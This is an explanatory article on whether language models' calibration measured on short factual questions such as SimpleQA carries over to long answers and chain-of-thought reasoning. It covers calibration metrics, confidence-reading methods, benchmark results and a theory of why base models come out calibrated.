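# Does calibration on short factual questions carry over to long answers and to reasoning?

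## Calibration and how it is measured on short factual questions

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, get many facts wrong, and their wrong answers usually read as smoothly as their right ones. Readers would therefore benefit from a reliable estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. A model's confidence is the probability that it gives, or that an observer takes it to give, that an answer is correct. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a model is calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level.

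Researchers have mostly measured calibration on short factual questions, which ask for one fact and have a single checkable answer of a few words, such as a date or a name. People also ask models for long explanations containing many facts and for multi-step calculations. Researchers have not settled whether calibration on short questions carries over to these other tasks, and any answer depends on how one defines and scores confidence.

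### Calibration error, discrimination and the Brier score

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and attaches one of three confidence levels to each answer.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 10 points |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 0 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the answers: 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.12. This model is overconfident, with an average confidence of 66% and an accuracy of 54%. That difference is also 12 points because no group is underconfident.

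Real confidence values rarely fall into a few distinct groups, so researchers sort them into bins before measuring calibration. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early and much-cited study from the AI company Anthropic, used ten bins holding equal numbers of predictions. Others use ten bins of equal width. The choice matters because opposite errors within a bin cancel. For example, a bin might hold ten answers at 82% confidence, all of them right, and ten at 88% confidence, seven of them right. The bin has 85% confidence and 85% accuracy, so it adds nothing to the calibration error, although each group is off by 18 percentage points.

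Besides calibration, a model needs discrimination, which is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the overall level of confidence. A model that gave 54% confidence to all 100 answers above would have a calibration error of zero, but its confidence would be no help in deciding which answers to check. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect score is 1, and chance is 0.5. The constant 54% model scores 0.5, and the model in the table scores about 0.66.

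If every 90% in the table is relabelled as 70% and every 60% as 50%, the calibration error drops to zero. The AUROC stays at 0.66 because the order of the answers has not changed. Temperature scaling has a similar effect in practice. It divides a model's raw scores by one fitted number before converting them to probabilities. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes fitting that number on 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions, which improves the calibration error but doesn't change the ranking of the confidence values, and so doesn't change the AUROC. Poor calibration with good discrimination is therefore easy to correct, at least on questions like those used for the fitting. Poor discrimination is harder to correct because relabelling can't add information that the confidence values lack.

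The Brier score combines both properties in one number. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. A wrong answer at 90% confidence contributes a squared difference of 0.81, and a right one only 0.01. The model in the table scores 0.246, slightly better than the constant 54% model's 0.248, and relabelling lowers its score to 0.226.

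*ConfidenceBench* (2026) used the Brier score to rank 15 leading models on 200 private questions. The most accurate model did not come first, and several models scored worse than a calibrated-random baseline despite reasonable accuracy. The ranking alone does not show whether a low-placed model had inflated confidence or could not tell its good answers from its bad ones, because the Brier score mixes the two problems.

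### Four ways to read a model's confidence

All of these metrics require a confidence value. The four common ways to get one measure different things.

The first uses the probability a language model assigns, at each step, to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). If a question lists its possible answers as (A), (B) and (C), the probability on each letter can serve as the confidence in that answer. In this format, Kadavath and colleagues found their largest models well calibrated across BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tests. These were base models, trained only to predict the next token. Post-trained models, which developers train further to follow instructions, looked miscalibrated on the same kind of test, but adjusting the temperature corrected most of the miscalibration. Replacing one option with "none of the above", a small change of format, lowered both accuracy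 and calibration.

Token probability works much less well as a measure of confidence when a question has no lettered options. The probability of an answer is split among all its phrasings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so a low probability may mean only that the answer can be phrased in many ways. Commercial services also often don't provide token probabilities.

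P(True) gets around the wording problem by turning any answer into a true-or-false question. The model first proposes an answer. It then receives the question and that answer together, and P(True) is the probability it assigns to "true" when asked whether the answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues found this harder for models than judging listed options, since models tend to find their own answers plausible. P(True) was well calibrated when the prompt contained worked examples and less so without them, and extra examples mostly improved calibration, with less effect on the AUROC. Showing the model several of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped. (The same study trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would answer correctly, a quantity called P(IK), for "probability that I know".)

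Stated confidence is the percentage a model writes when asked how confident it is in an answer. This is the easiest method because it needs no access to the model's internals and works on any chatbot. But the percentage is also generated text, and nothing guarantees that it matches the probabilities that produced the answer. A model can learn to favor certain numbers, just as it learns to favor certain phrases.

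Answer frequency measures a model's confidence by how consistently it gives the same answer, without using what it writes about its own confidence. Researchers ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the sampling, and count how often the most common answer comes back. This requires deciding which answers count as the same, and grouping them by meaning gives what researchers call semantic calibration. If a model is evenly split between two answers, one of them will usually come up more than half the time by luck, so the most common answer's frequency is biased upward when it is measured on the same samples used to pick that answer. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, avoid this by choosing the answer on one half of the samples and measuring its frequency on the other half. They also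 warn that frequency measures agreement, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

The four readings could differ for the same question. If many web pages repeat a wrong founding year for a small town, a model trained on them might give that year 98 times out of 100, an answer frequency of 98%. Asked for a percentage, it might write 60% if its post-training rewarded caution about obscure dates. The token probability of the reply would depend on whether the model tends to write the bare year or a full sentence. P(True) could take any value, since judging a given date is a different task from recalling one. A claim that a model is calibrated therefore needs to specify which reading it refers to.

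### SimpleQA and its two calibration tests

The standard short test of recent years is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024 (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Human annotators wrote its 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Each question must have one indisputable answer that does not change over time, so a question can ask which city Barack and Michelle Obama met in, but not just where they met. A second annotator answered each question without seeing the first one's answer, and the team kept only questions on which the two agreed.

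To estimate how many errors remained in the benchmark, the team had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the questions. An automatic grader marked 56 of those answers as wrong. Of these, 15 were the grader's mistakes and 13 were the annotator's, such as giving a year when the question asked for a full date. The other 28 came from faults in the questions, such as reputable websites giving contradictory answers. The team therefore estimated that about 3% of the benchmark is wrong, which is too little to explain the large gaps between confidence and accuracy described below.

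While writing each question, the annotator saw four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one response was wrong. This is a sensible way to make the test hard, but it biases the results towards overconfidence. Suppose a model has 90% confidence on each of ten questions, and reliably gets nine right and the tenth wrong. The model is perfectly calibrated on those ten questions, but the filter removes the nine it gets right, leaving one question on which it has 90% confidence and a wrong answer. The effect should be strongest for GPT-4 and its close relatives, and weaker for models that make different mistakes.

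A grader, itself a language model, compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response that names the wrong footballer counts as incorrect even if it adds "I am not totally sure", while "I don't know" counts as not attempted. The "not attempted" grade is a crude measure of confidence, since declining in effect signals confidence below some threshold. Models in 2024 declined at very different rates. GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and declined only 1%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and declined 35%. On the questions each model attempted, Claude was more accurate, at 44.5% against GPT-4o's 38.0%.

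Wei and colleagues then ran two tests of calibration itself on four OpenAI models. In the first, they asked for a best guess and a percentage confidence in it. Answers given with higher confidence were more often right, and the larger models were better calibrated than their smaller versions, but all four models were overconfident. In the second, they asked each question 100 times and measured the frequency of the most common answer. Accuracy rose with this frequency for all four models and roughly equalled it for o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering.

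That second result gave considerable support to the idea that models "know what they know". One reason to discount it a little is that the team grouped answers by exact text match, so "20 November 1968" and "November 20, 1968" would count as different answers. Splitting answers lowers the measured frequency, which makes a model look better calibrated if it repeats itself more often than it is right. It is hard to tell from the published curves how much this improved o1-preview's apparent calibration.

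### The same tests on newer models

Wang and colleagues repeated both kinds of measurement on SimpleQA with five commercial models in May 2026. They sampled 50 answers per question and had a language model group them by meaning, which avoids the problem with exact matching. Their results are below, with the plain same-batch frequency in the last column. Measuring on held-out samples lowers each of those figures by 0.02 or less and does not change their order.

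| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, answer frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4.20 | 23% | 0.61 | 0.36 |

In 2024 the two tests largely agreed on which models were better calibrated, but here they disagree. Claude Opus 4.6 is by far the best of the five models when calibration is measured by stated confidence, but it is well behind when measured by answer frequency. GPT-5.4 is poor on the first measure and close to the best on the second. Claude's most common answer came up 83.5% of the time on average and was right 48% of the time. The difference between those averages is almost exactly its calibration error, so the error is nearly all overconfidence. Claude repeated wrong answers very consistently,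 but the confidence percentages it stated were much lower than its answer frequencies.

None of the five models came as close to the diagonal on answer frequency as o1-preview seemed to. That may reflect the better grouping or the particular models tested; the researchers ran Grok without its reasoning mode, for example. For the stated-confidence column, Wang and colleagues counted any response without a readable percentage as 100% confidence, which would inflate the error of a model that often left the number out. I would therefore trust the ordering more than the second decimal.

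### SimpleQA Verified and the standings in late 2026

SimpleQA has faults that the 3% estimate does not capture. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) found wrong reference answers, an uneven mix of topics and heavy repetition, including 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. They cut the set to 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates, rebalancing topics and answer types, and settling conflicts between sources. They added acceptable ranges for numerical answers, so that a longitude need not match to the last digit. They also dropped questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all answered correctly, so the new set favors questions that models get wrong, much as the old one did.

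Repeated questions affect measured calibration as well as accuracy. If a model is overconfident about Colombian founding dates, the average counts nearly the same weakness 119 times, as if each were a separate finding.

Accuracy on the cleaned set has risen quickly. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in December 2025. Google has since moved on to Gemini 4, so the second figure shows how fast scores have risen but may not be the current best. Comparisons between developers are less reliable, because models differ so much in how often they guess. According to the *SimpleQA Verified* page of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions when given only the question and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, against 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In August 2026 Epoch AI retired its old scores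 and began telling models that a wrong guess carries no penalty. The average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%. The new scores measure more cleanly what models can recall, but they no longer show whether a model would have declined to answer without that instruction.

The more informative late-2026 figures for that second ability come from a different closed-book test of facts, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, while Gemini 4 Carbon leads the overall index with 54. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, uses the public part of the benchmark and subtracts wrong answers from right ones, counting declined questions as zero. Mythos 5.1 scores 0.57, slightly below the older Mythos 5, but the difference is within the margin of error. It declines less often than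 Mythos 5, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. A newer model can therefore recall more facts without being better at judging when to decline.

This autumn's evidence on stated confidence is not encouraging. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) tested models on questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA, an older trivia collection, using a prompt adapted from SimpleQA's. Models across families consistently gave high confidence to wrong answers. When a model declined to answer, its stated confidence was almost always near zero, so it added little information to the refusal. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as agents answering questions from evidence rather than from memory. Of 167 wrong answers, 120 came with stated confidence above 80%.

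The 72% figure does not necessarily show poor calibration. A calibrated model that gave every answer at 95% confidence would have all of its wrong answers above 80%. The more damaging result in the same study is the accuracy of answers given at 90 to 100% confidence, which was far lower than those confidence levels imply.

### What SimpleQA leaves open

Wei and colleagues chose short questions because a long response can contain dozens of claims, and someone would have to check each one. The main limitation they state is that it is "an open research question" whether a model's ability to give factual short answers correlates with its ability to write long responses full of facts. OpenAI's public announcement, *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), repeats the point in nearly the same words.

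Whether calibration carries over from short questions to long answers is a separate question from whether accuracy does. Suppose a model answers 80% of short questions correctly, with 80% confidence, but only 60% of the claims in its long answers are true. If its confidence in those claims also drops to 60%, its accuracy has not carried over, but its calibration may have. If another model is right 80% of the time in both settings, but its confidence rises from 80% on short questions to 95% on the claims in its long answers, its accuracy has carried over and its calibration has not.

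## What it means for calibration to transfer

A researcher who says that calibration transfers from short factual questions to another task could mean any of five things. Each of these claims can be true while another is false, as small invented examples show.

- Calibration error stays low on the new task. Suppose a model gives its trivia answers either 90% or 50% confidence, and is right 90% and 50% of the time. On arithmetic it gives every answer 60% and gets 60% right. The calibration error is zero on both tasks, but on arithmetic the confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.
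- Discrimination survives, even if the level of confidence is off. Suppose instead that 60% of the arithmetic answers at 90% confidence are right, and 20% of those at 50%. The confidence is 30 points too high throughout. It still picks out the better answers, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.74 on trivia if each level covers half the answers.
- Models keep their ranking. Two models with calibration errors of 0.05 and 0.10 on trivia might have errors of 0.25 and 0.40 on arithmetic. The same model is ahead on both tasks, and neither is calibrated on arithmetic.
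- Training for calibration on one task improves it on another. If training on trivia cuts the arithmetic error from 0.30 to 0.20, the training has carried over, but the model is still badly calibrated on arithmetic. The benefit can also run one way only, as *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found for corrections fitted on easier and harder sets of math problems.
- Confidence in a fact asked alone predicts accuracy when the same fact appears in a long answer. Suppose a model gives half of 100 dates 90% confidence and the other half 50% when asked for them one at a time. If it then writes biographies and gets 70% of the dates right in each half, the earlier confidence predicts nothing, although a fresh confidence of 70% in every written date would be perfectly calibrated. If it gets 90% and 50% right but puts 99% on every date it writes, the earlier confidence predicts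 well and the confidence inside the biographies is far too high.

Which claim matters depends on the use. An app that shows people a percentage needs low calibration error, while an editor deciding which statements to check first needs only discrimination, meaning confidence scores that tend to rank true statements above false ones. Wei and colleagues did not settle whether short and long answers are correlated, and that question is closest to the claim about ranking.

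### What changes between one task and another

Going from "In what year was she born?" to "Write her biography" changes the subject matter, the form of the answer and usually the difficulty. If calibration gets worse, the comparison can't show which change caused it.

A change in subject matter can make a calibrated model miscalibrated, because calibration error is an average over a particular set of questions. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, give the example of a model that is underconfident about the capitals of US states and overconfident about citations for mathematical theorems. Suppose it gives every answer 70% confidence, and gets 90% of the capitals and 50% of the citations right. It is then perfectly calibrated on an even mixture of the two, but has a calibration error of 0.20 on citations alone.

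Their remedy, multicalibration, requires confidence to match accuracy within each of many groups of questions, which may overlap. This gives some protection when the subject matter changes. For example, a model calibrated separately on questions about capitals and questions about citations will stay calibrated on any mixture of the two. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) proves more general results of this kind. The protection depends on how well the chosen groups can capture the difference between the old questions and the new ones, so calibration on capitals and citations does not guarantee calibration on long division.

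The effect of subject matter on calibration varies in practice. *Zuse* (2026), which describes a model for decision tasks in European languages, found that the gap between confidence and accuracy varied across languages by little more than sampling noise. The gap varied by task instead, so a new task needed its own calibration, while a new language needed less recalibration.

The form of the answer can affect calibration even when the facts are of the same kind, and the effect can depend on how confidence is measured. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) built questions from fixed templates and varied the number of correct answers, for instance by widening the range of years in which a person could have won an award. Going from one correct answer to six raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B from 48.0% to 61.7%.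 Its confidence as measured by answer frequency fell from 51.3% to 35.9%, because the model spread its responses over several correct answers. Difficulty can't explain this fall, since the questions became easier. The model's stated confidence hardly moved, from 94.8% to 92.3%, and was far too high throughout.

### Difficulty alone can break calibration

Calibration error is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and overall accuracy. Overconfidence in one group of answers and underconfidence in another can cancel in the overall gap, but not in the calibration error. If group *b* holds a share *w* of the answers, then

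calibration error = Σ *w*<sub>b</sub> |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>| ≥ |overall accuracy − mean confidence|.

Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that the usual calibration error and several related measures are at least as large as the gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy. If a model averages 80% confidence on each of two tests and gets 80% right on the first but 50% on the second, its calibration error on the second is at least 0.30. To stay calibrated, a model has to lower its average confidence by as much as its accuracy falls.

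Models often don't lower their confidence enough when questions get harder. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested this with a task whose difficulty they could adjust while keeping everything else the same. They told a model a person's sex and the age the person had already reached, then asked it to guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables gave the true probability. With a one-year margin, models averaged 34.2% confidence but had a 9.6% chance of being right. With a 20-year margin they were underconfident, averaging 80.5% confidence with a 92.0% chance of being right. Psychologists have long observed the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It doesn't require a general bias towards overconfidence, because any confidence that follows accuracy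 only loosely will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

The size of the effect differed greatly between the 11 models, all from 2024 and 2025. Michael and colleagues measured the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, which would be 0 for a model that fully adjusted its confidence and about 1 for a model whose confidence did not change. The slope averaged 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the six others. Even the reasoning models may adjust less well on other questions, because these questions state the margin, and a model has less warning that an obscure date or a long calculation is hard.

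Translation is a milder test of transfer, since it can make the same questions harder. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points outside English, while confidence fell by only 1.8. On reasoning questions alone, both fell by 1.4 points.

### When 80% confidence should become 94%

When the difficulty of the questions changes, how miscalibrated a model becomes depends on what happens to its confidence signal. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 test answers right and gives each answer a confidence of either 0.8 or 0.2. It gives 0.8 to 40 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, and 0.2 to the rest. It is perfectly calibrated on this test, because 40 of the 50 answers at 0.8 are right and 10 of the 50 at 0.2 are right.

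Suppose the model gets 80 of 100 questions right on an easier test. If it still gives a confidence of 0.8 to four-fifths of its right answers (64) and one-fifth of its wrong ones (4), 94% of those 68 answers are right. Of the other 32 answers, which it gives 0.2, half are right.

Odds give the same result more quickly:

new odds = old odds × (new ratio of right to wrong answers ÷ old ratio).

A confidence of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. If accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, the ratio of right to wrong answers rises from 1 to 4, which multiplies those odds by 4 and gives 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) use this correction in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* for medical risk scores that move between populations in which a disease is more or less common. The correction also applies when accuracy falls. If a model is calibrated on a test where its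 accuracy is 80% and moves to one where its accuracy is 50%, the answers it gives with 0.8 confidence will be right only half the time.

This argument depends on the assumption about the signal, which statisticians call label shift. The assumption would fail if accuracy rose from 50% to 80% because the new test contained only the kind of question that the model answers with 0.8 confidence. Those answers would still be right 80% of the time, so multiplying the odds would make a calibrated model miscalibrated.

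| | Original test | Easier test, same signal pattern | Easier test, different mix of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Right among answers at 0.8 | 80% | 94% | 80% |
| Right among answers at 0.2 | 20% | 50% | no such answers |
| Mean confidence | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

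The last row is a warning against relying on the Brier score alone, which does not register either change.

Van Amsterdam (2024) proves the general versions of both results for medical prediction in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*. If only the proportion of positive cases changes, and the positive and negative cases each look as they did before, discrimination stays the same but calibration generally does not. If the mix of cases changes but the chance of a positive outcome for each kind of case does not, a perfectly calibrated predictor stays calibrated, but its discrimination usually changes. So when a study finds both calibration and discrimination unchanged, the most likely reason is that its two settings hardly differed.

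The guarantee that calibration transfers also requires every kind of case in the new setting to have appeared in the old one. A set of questions with one-word answers contains no paragraph-long answers, so this guarantee doesn't extend from short answers to long ones.

The label shift assumption will often fail for language models too, because harder questions can change what wrong answers look like. A wrong answer to an easy sum may come from a slip that leaves the model's confidence low, while a wrong answer to a long sum may look as plausible as a right one and so get higher confidence. Van Amsterdam notes a similar problem with diagnostic tests, whose ability to tell the sick from the healthy varies in practice with how common the disease is. Comparing the AUROC on both tasks is a partial check, since a clear change rules out label shift but an unchanged AUROC does not prove it.

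These shifts matter most when a system uses a confidence threshold to decide whether to answer. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports that a threshold set on easy questions let through hard ones with a 23% error rate for one model, well above the permitted level. A threshold set on hard questions rejected almost every easy one.

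### The constant guess, and other controls

In the easier test with the same signal pattern, the model's confidence is useful, but its calibration error is 0.19. A model that always gave 0.8 would have an error of zero, like the constant 54% guess described earlier. Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing all the confidence values with their average never increases the calibration error, whatever the outcomes.

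A model's calibration error can increase even when its confidence scores become perfect at separating right answers from wrong ones. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) has an example equivalent to a model answering two equally common questions, always getting one right and the other wrong. If the model gives both answers a confidence of 0.5, its calibration error is zero. If it gives the right answer 0.51 and the wrong one 0.49, the scores separate them perfectly, but the error rises to 0.49.

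A low calibration error on a new task therefore means little unless it is compared with the error of a constant guess. The constant should be the model's average accuracy on the old task, because calculating its accuracy on the new task requires the answers. The constant's calibration error is the difference in accuracy between the two tasks, so it is low when they are about equally hard for the model. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, included this control when they trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction. On multiplication and division, where accuracy was similar, the trained confidence had a calibration error of 19.0 points and the constant 8.5. On questions with several right answers, which were much easier for the model, the trained confidence had an error of 16.4 points and the constant 31.1. Without the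 constant, the trained confidence would have seemed to transfer about equally well to both tasks.

AUROC identifies a constant guess because the guess always scores 0.5. Comparing the model's Brier score with the constant's also helps. In the example above, the model and the constant 0.8 both score 0.16, but correcting the model's two confidence levels to 0.94 and 0.5 lowers its score to 0.12, so its confidence did carry information. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) argues that people should compare systems only by scores of the Brier type, never by calibration error. That is reasonable advice for choosing a system, but it is too strict for finding out what failed to transfer, because such a score can stay the same while calibration gets much worse.

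A transfer test also has to measure confidence the same way on both tasks. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five open models fixed and measured each answer's token probability after different preceding text. Mean confidence rose from 0.15 after a bare question to 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer, and the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76. A researcher who changed the prompt along with the task could mistake a shift of that size for a success or failure of transfer.

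Difficulty must be controlled for separately, most simply by comparing subsets of the two tasks on which the model is equally accurate. Any remaining difference in calibration must then come from the subject, the form or the confidence signal itself. To test claims about training, the trained model can also be compared with one whose confidence has only been lowered by a fixed amount. If a model is overconfident everywhere, that adjustment will reduce its calibration error on nearly any task, even though the model has learned nothing about which of its answers are wrong.

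## Why short answers can come out calibrated, and when reasoning breaks this

Base models can be calibrated on both trivia and mathematics if they answer immediately. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple propose an explanation for why this happens and why the calibration often disappears when a model reasons before answering or goes through post-training. They measure confidence by how often a model gives each answer, so their explanation does not cover confidence that models state as a percentage.

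### From predicting tokens to calibrated answers

Nakkiran and colleagues study semantic calibration, which groups answers by meaning, so "1932" and "The bridge opened in 1932" count as the same answer. They compare the most common answer's share of the samples with how often that answer is right.

Training a base model to predict the next token doesn't obviously make the two match. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual text, and this loss doesn't group texts by meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues connect the loss to the match with a three-step argument, but they prove only one of the steps in full.

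They prove that a miscalibrated model could always lower its loss by a simple reweighting of its answers. Suppose that on each of many questions, a model's most common answer has 70% of the probability but is right only 60% of the time. If the model multiplied the probability of every response giving that answer by 0.64, and rescaled the total to 100%, the answer's share would fall to 60%. The loss per question would fall by

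0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.3) ≈ 0.023.

The general proof uses a slight reweighting of the most common answer, by an amount *t*(*c*) that depends only on its confidence *c*. This changes the loss in proportion to the average of *t*(*c*) × (*c* − *r*), where *r* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A negative *t* lowers the loss at levels where confidence is too high, and a positive *t* lowers it where confidence is too low. If confidence matches accuracy at every level, the average is zero for any *t*, and because the loss is convex, larger reweightings can't lower it either. So a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no reweighting of this kind lowers its loss.

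Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a model is nearly calibrated if and only if adjusting its confidence would lower its loss only slightly. This possible reduction in loss shrinks roughly with the square of the miscalibration. Correcting a gap of two percentage points, from 70% to 68%, would lower the loss by only about 0.001, so training puts little pressure on the model to fix small errors.

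The second step assumes that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused. This is weaker than assuming that the model is the best possible, since improvements that are hard to learn may remain. An earlier theorem gives the assumption some support. If small networks can express a set of adjustments, then a slightly larger network with the lowest possible loss for its size would gain almost nothing from them. But the theorem applies only to the best networks of a given size, which actual training may not find.

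The assumption also has to hold on each set of test questions separately, because errors on two subjects can cancel out when the sets are combined. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the assumption is likely to hold for each set when a model can easily tell the sets apart, as it can with trivia and school mathematics, because it can then learn a different adjustment for each. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect calibration on both. They would expect less calibration on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, because its questions don't resemble a typical sample of the training data.

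They use the same assumption to explain why image classifiers are often less well calibrated than base language models. Language model developers usually stop training before the loss on unseen data starts to rise. Classifier developers care mainly about the number of errors and often train past that point, which can leave a classifier accurate but overconfident.

### Why a model must foresee its answer

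To carry out the reweighting, a language model has to change the probability of each token as it writes, because it can't directly change the probability of a complete answer. This requires predicting which answers each continuation is likely to lead to.

Suppose a model is asked what year a bridge opened, and it gives 1932 a 70% chance and 1934 a 30% chance. Half of its responses begin with the year itself and half with "The", the start of a full sentence. To lower the probability of 1932 to 60%, the model would have to change the first token's probabilities as follows:

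| First token | Old probability | Chance that the response gives 1932 | Multiplier | New probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1932" | 35% | 100% | 0.64 | 30% |
| "1934" | 15% | 0% | 1 | 20% |
| "The" | 50% | 70% | 0.75 | 50% |

The multiplier is 1 − 0.36 × the chance that the response gives 1932. For responses that begin with "The", the same correction applies later, when the model reaches the year. So the model has to estimate at every token how likely its response is to end in the leading answer.

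Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit added to the model could do the reweighting if it had these estimates, but not that training would find such a circuit. For their experiments, they use a simpler condition: a base model should be calibrated if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. This prediction doesn't depend on which answer is right, so researchers can check the condition without an answer key.

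### What the theory predicts

A base model that answers immediately should be calibrated on trivia and mathematics, because it can usually predict from the question how its answers would be distributed. This should hold whether it replies with one word or a sentence. It should also hold regardless of the model's accuracy, since a weak model that divides its probability among many guesses can be as well calibrated as a strong one.

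Post-training can break this calibration if it replaces cross-entropy with a different objective. Suppose that, given a model's evidence, one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. The model will be right 60% of the time if it always gives the first answer, but only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) if it gives the two answers in those proportions. Rewarding right answers therefore pushes the frequency of the first answer towards 100%, while that answer's chance of being right stays at 60%. The theory doesn't predict calibration after such training, though it doesn't rule it out. The theory still applies to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, because this also uses cross-entropy.

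Chain of thought can break calibration even in a base model. On a hard problem, the model usually can't predict its final answer from the question alone, because reaching that answer takes the extra computation that reasoning provides. It therefore can't make the adjustments that would correct its confidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had already made versions of these predictions. Their own paper adds a single explanation for all the predictions and a larger test.

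### The test on trivia and mathematics

The researchers ran over 650 evaluations on base and post-trained models, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The factual questions came from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The math problems came from GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2, which consists mostly of competition-level problems. Each prompt included five examples, answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or with a chain of thought. The researchers sampled 50 responses per question and used another language model to group them where matching the text was not enough. They tested chain of thought only on the math problems.

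| | Direct answers | Chain of thought, mathematics only |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Nearly all well calibrated on all four sets | Underconfident |
| Post-trained models | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct |

The base models stayed calibrated on mathematics when they answered directly, which is good evidence that calibration can carry over from facts to mathematics. They lost that calibration when they reasoned first, so the change of subject alone can't explain the loss. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, and calibration error showed no relation to accuracy. In older multiple-choice tests, by contrast, Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated.

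On the competition problems, the base version of Qwen3-14B had calibration errors of about 0.02 and 0.03 with the two direct answer styles. The other four combinations of model version and answer style had errors from 0.15 to 0.95. An error of 0.95 requires a model to give nearly the same answer every time and almost always be wrong. This could come from extreme overconfidence or from a failure to follow the answer format, so the highest values deserve some caution.

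With chain of thought, the post-trained models show a pattern like the hard-easy effect described earlier. Their confidence is too low on the easier problems and too high on the harder ones. The theory predicts that calibration may fail here, but not whether confidence will be too high or too low.

### Why reasoning left base models underconfident

The base models are underconfident because their most common answer can be right almost every time even when they don't give it very often.

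Suppose a base model reasons through a word problem 50 times. It gets the right answer in 32 samples, and various slips in the other 18 lead to a dozen different wrong answers. The right answer easily wins the vote with a 64% share. If the same thing happens on every problem, the model has 64% confidence and 100% accuracy, for a calibration error of 0.36. The error arises because calibration here compares the model's confidence, which matches how often a single attempt is right, with how often the vote is right.

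Correcting this by raising the leading answer's share from 64% to 100% would lower the loss by −ln 0.64 ≈ 0.45 per problem, about 20 times the gain in the earlier example. If the theory is right, training can't achieve this reduction because the model would have to favor reasoning that leads to that answer from the first word, before it has worked the answer out.

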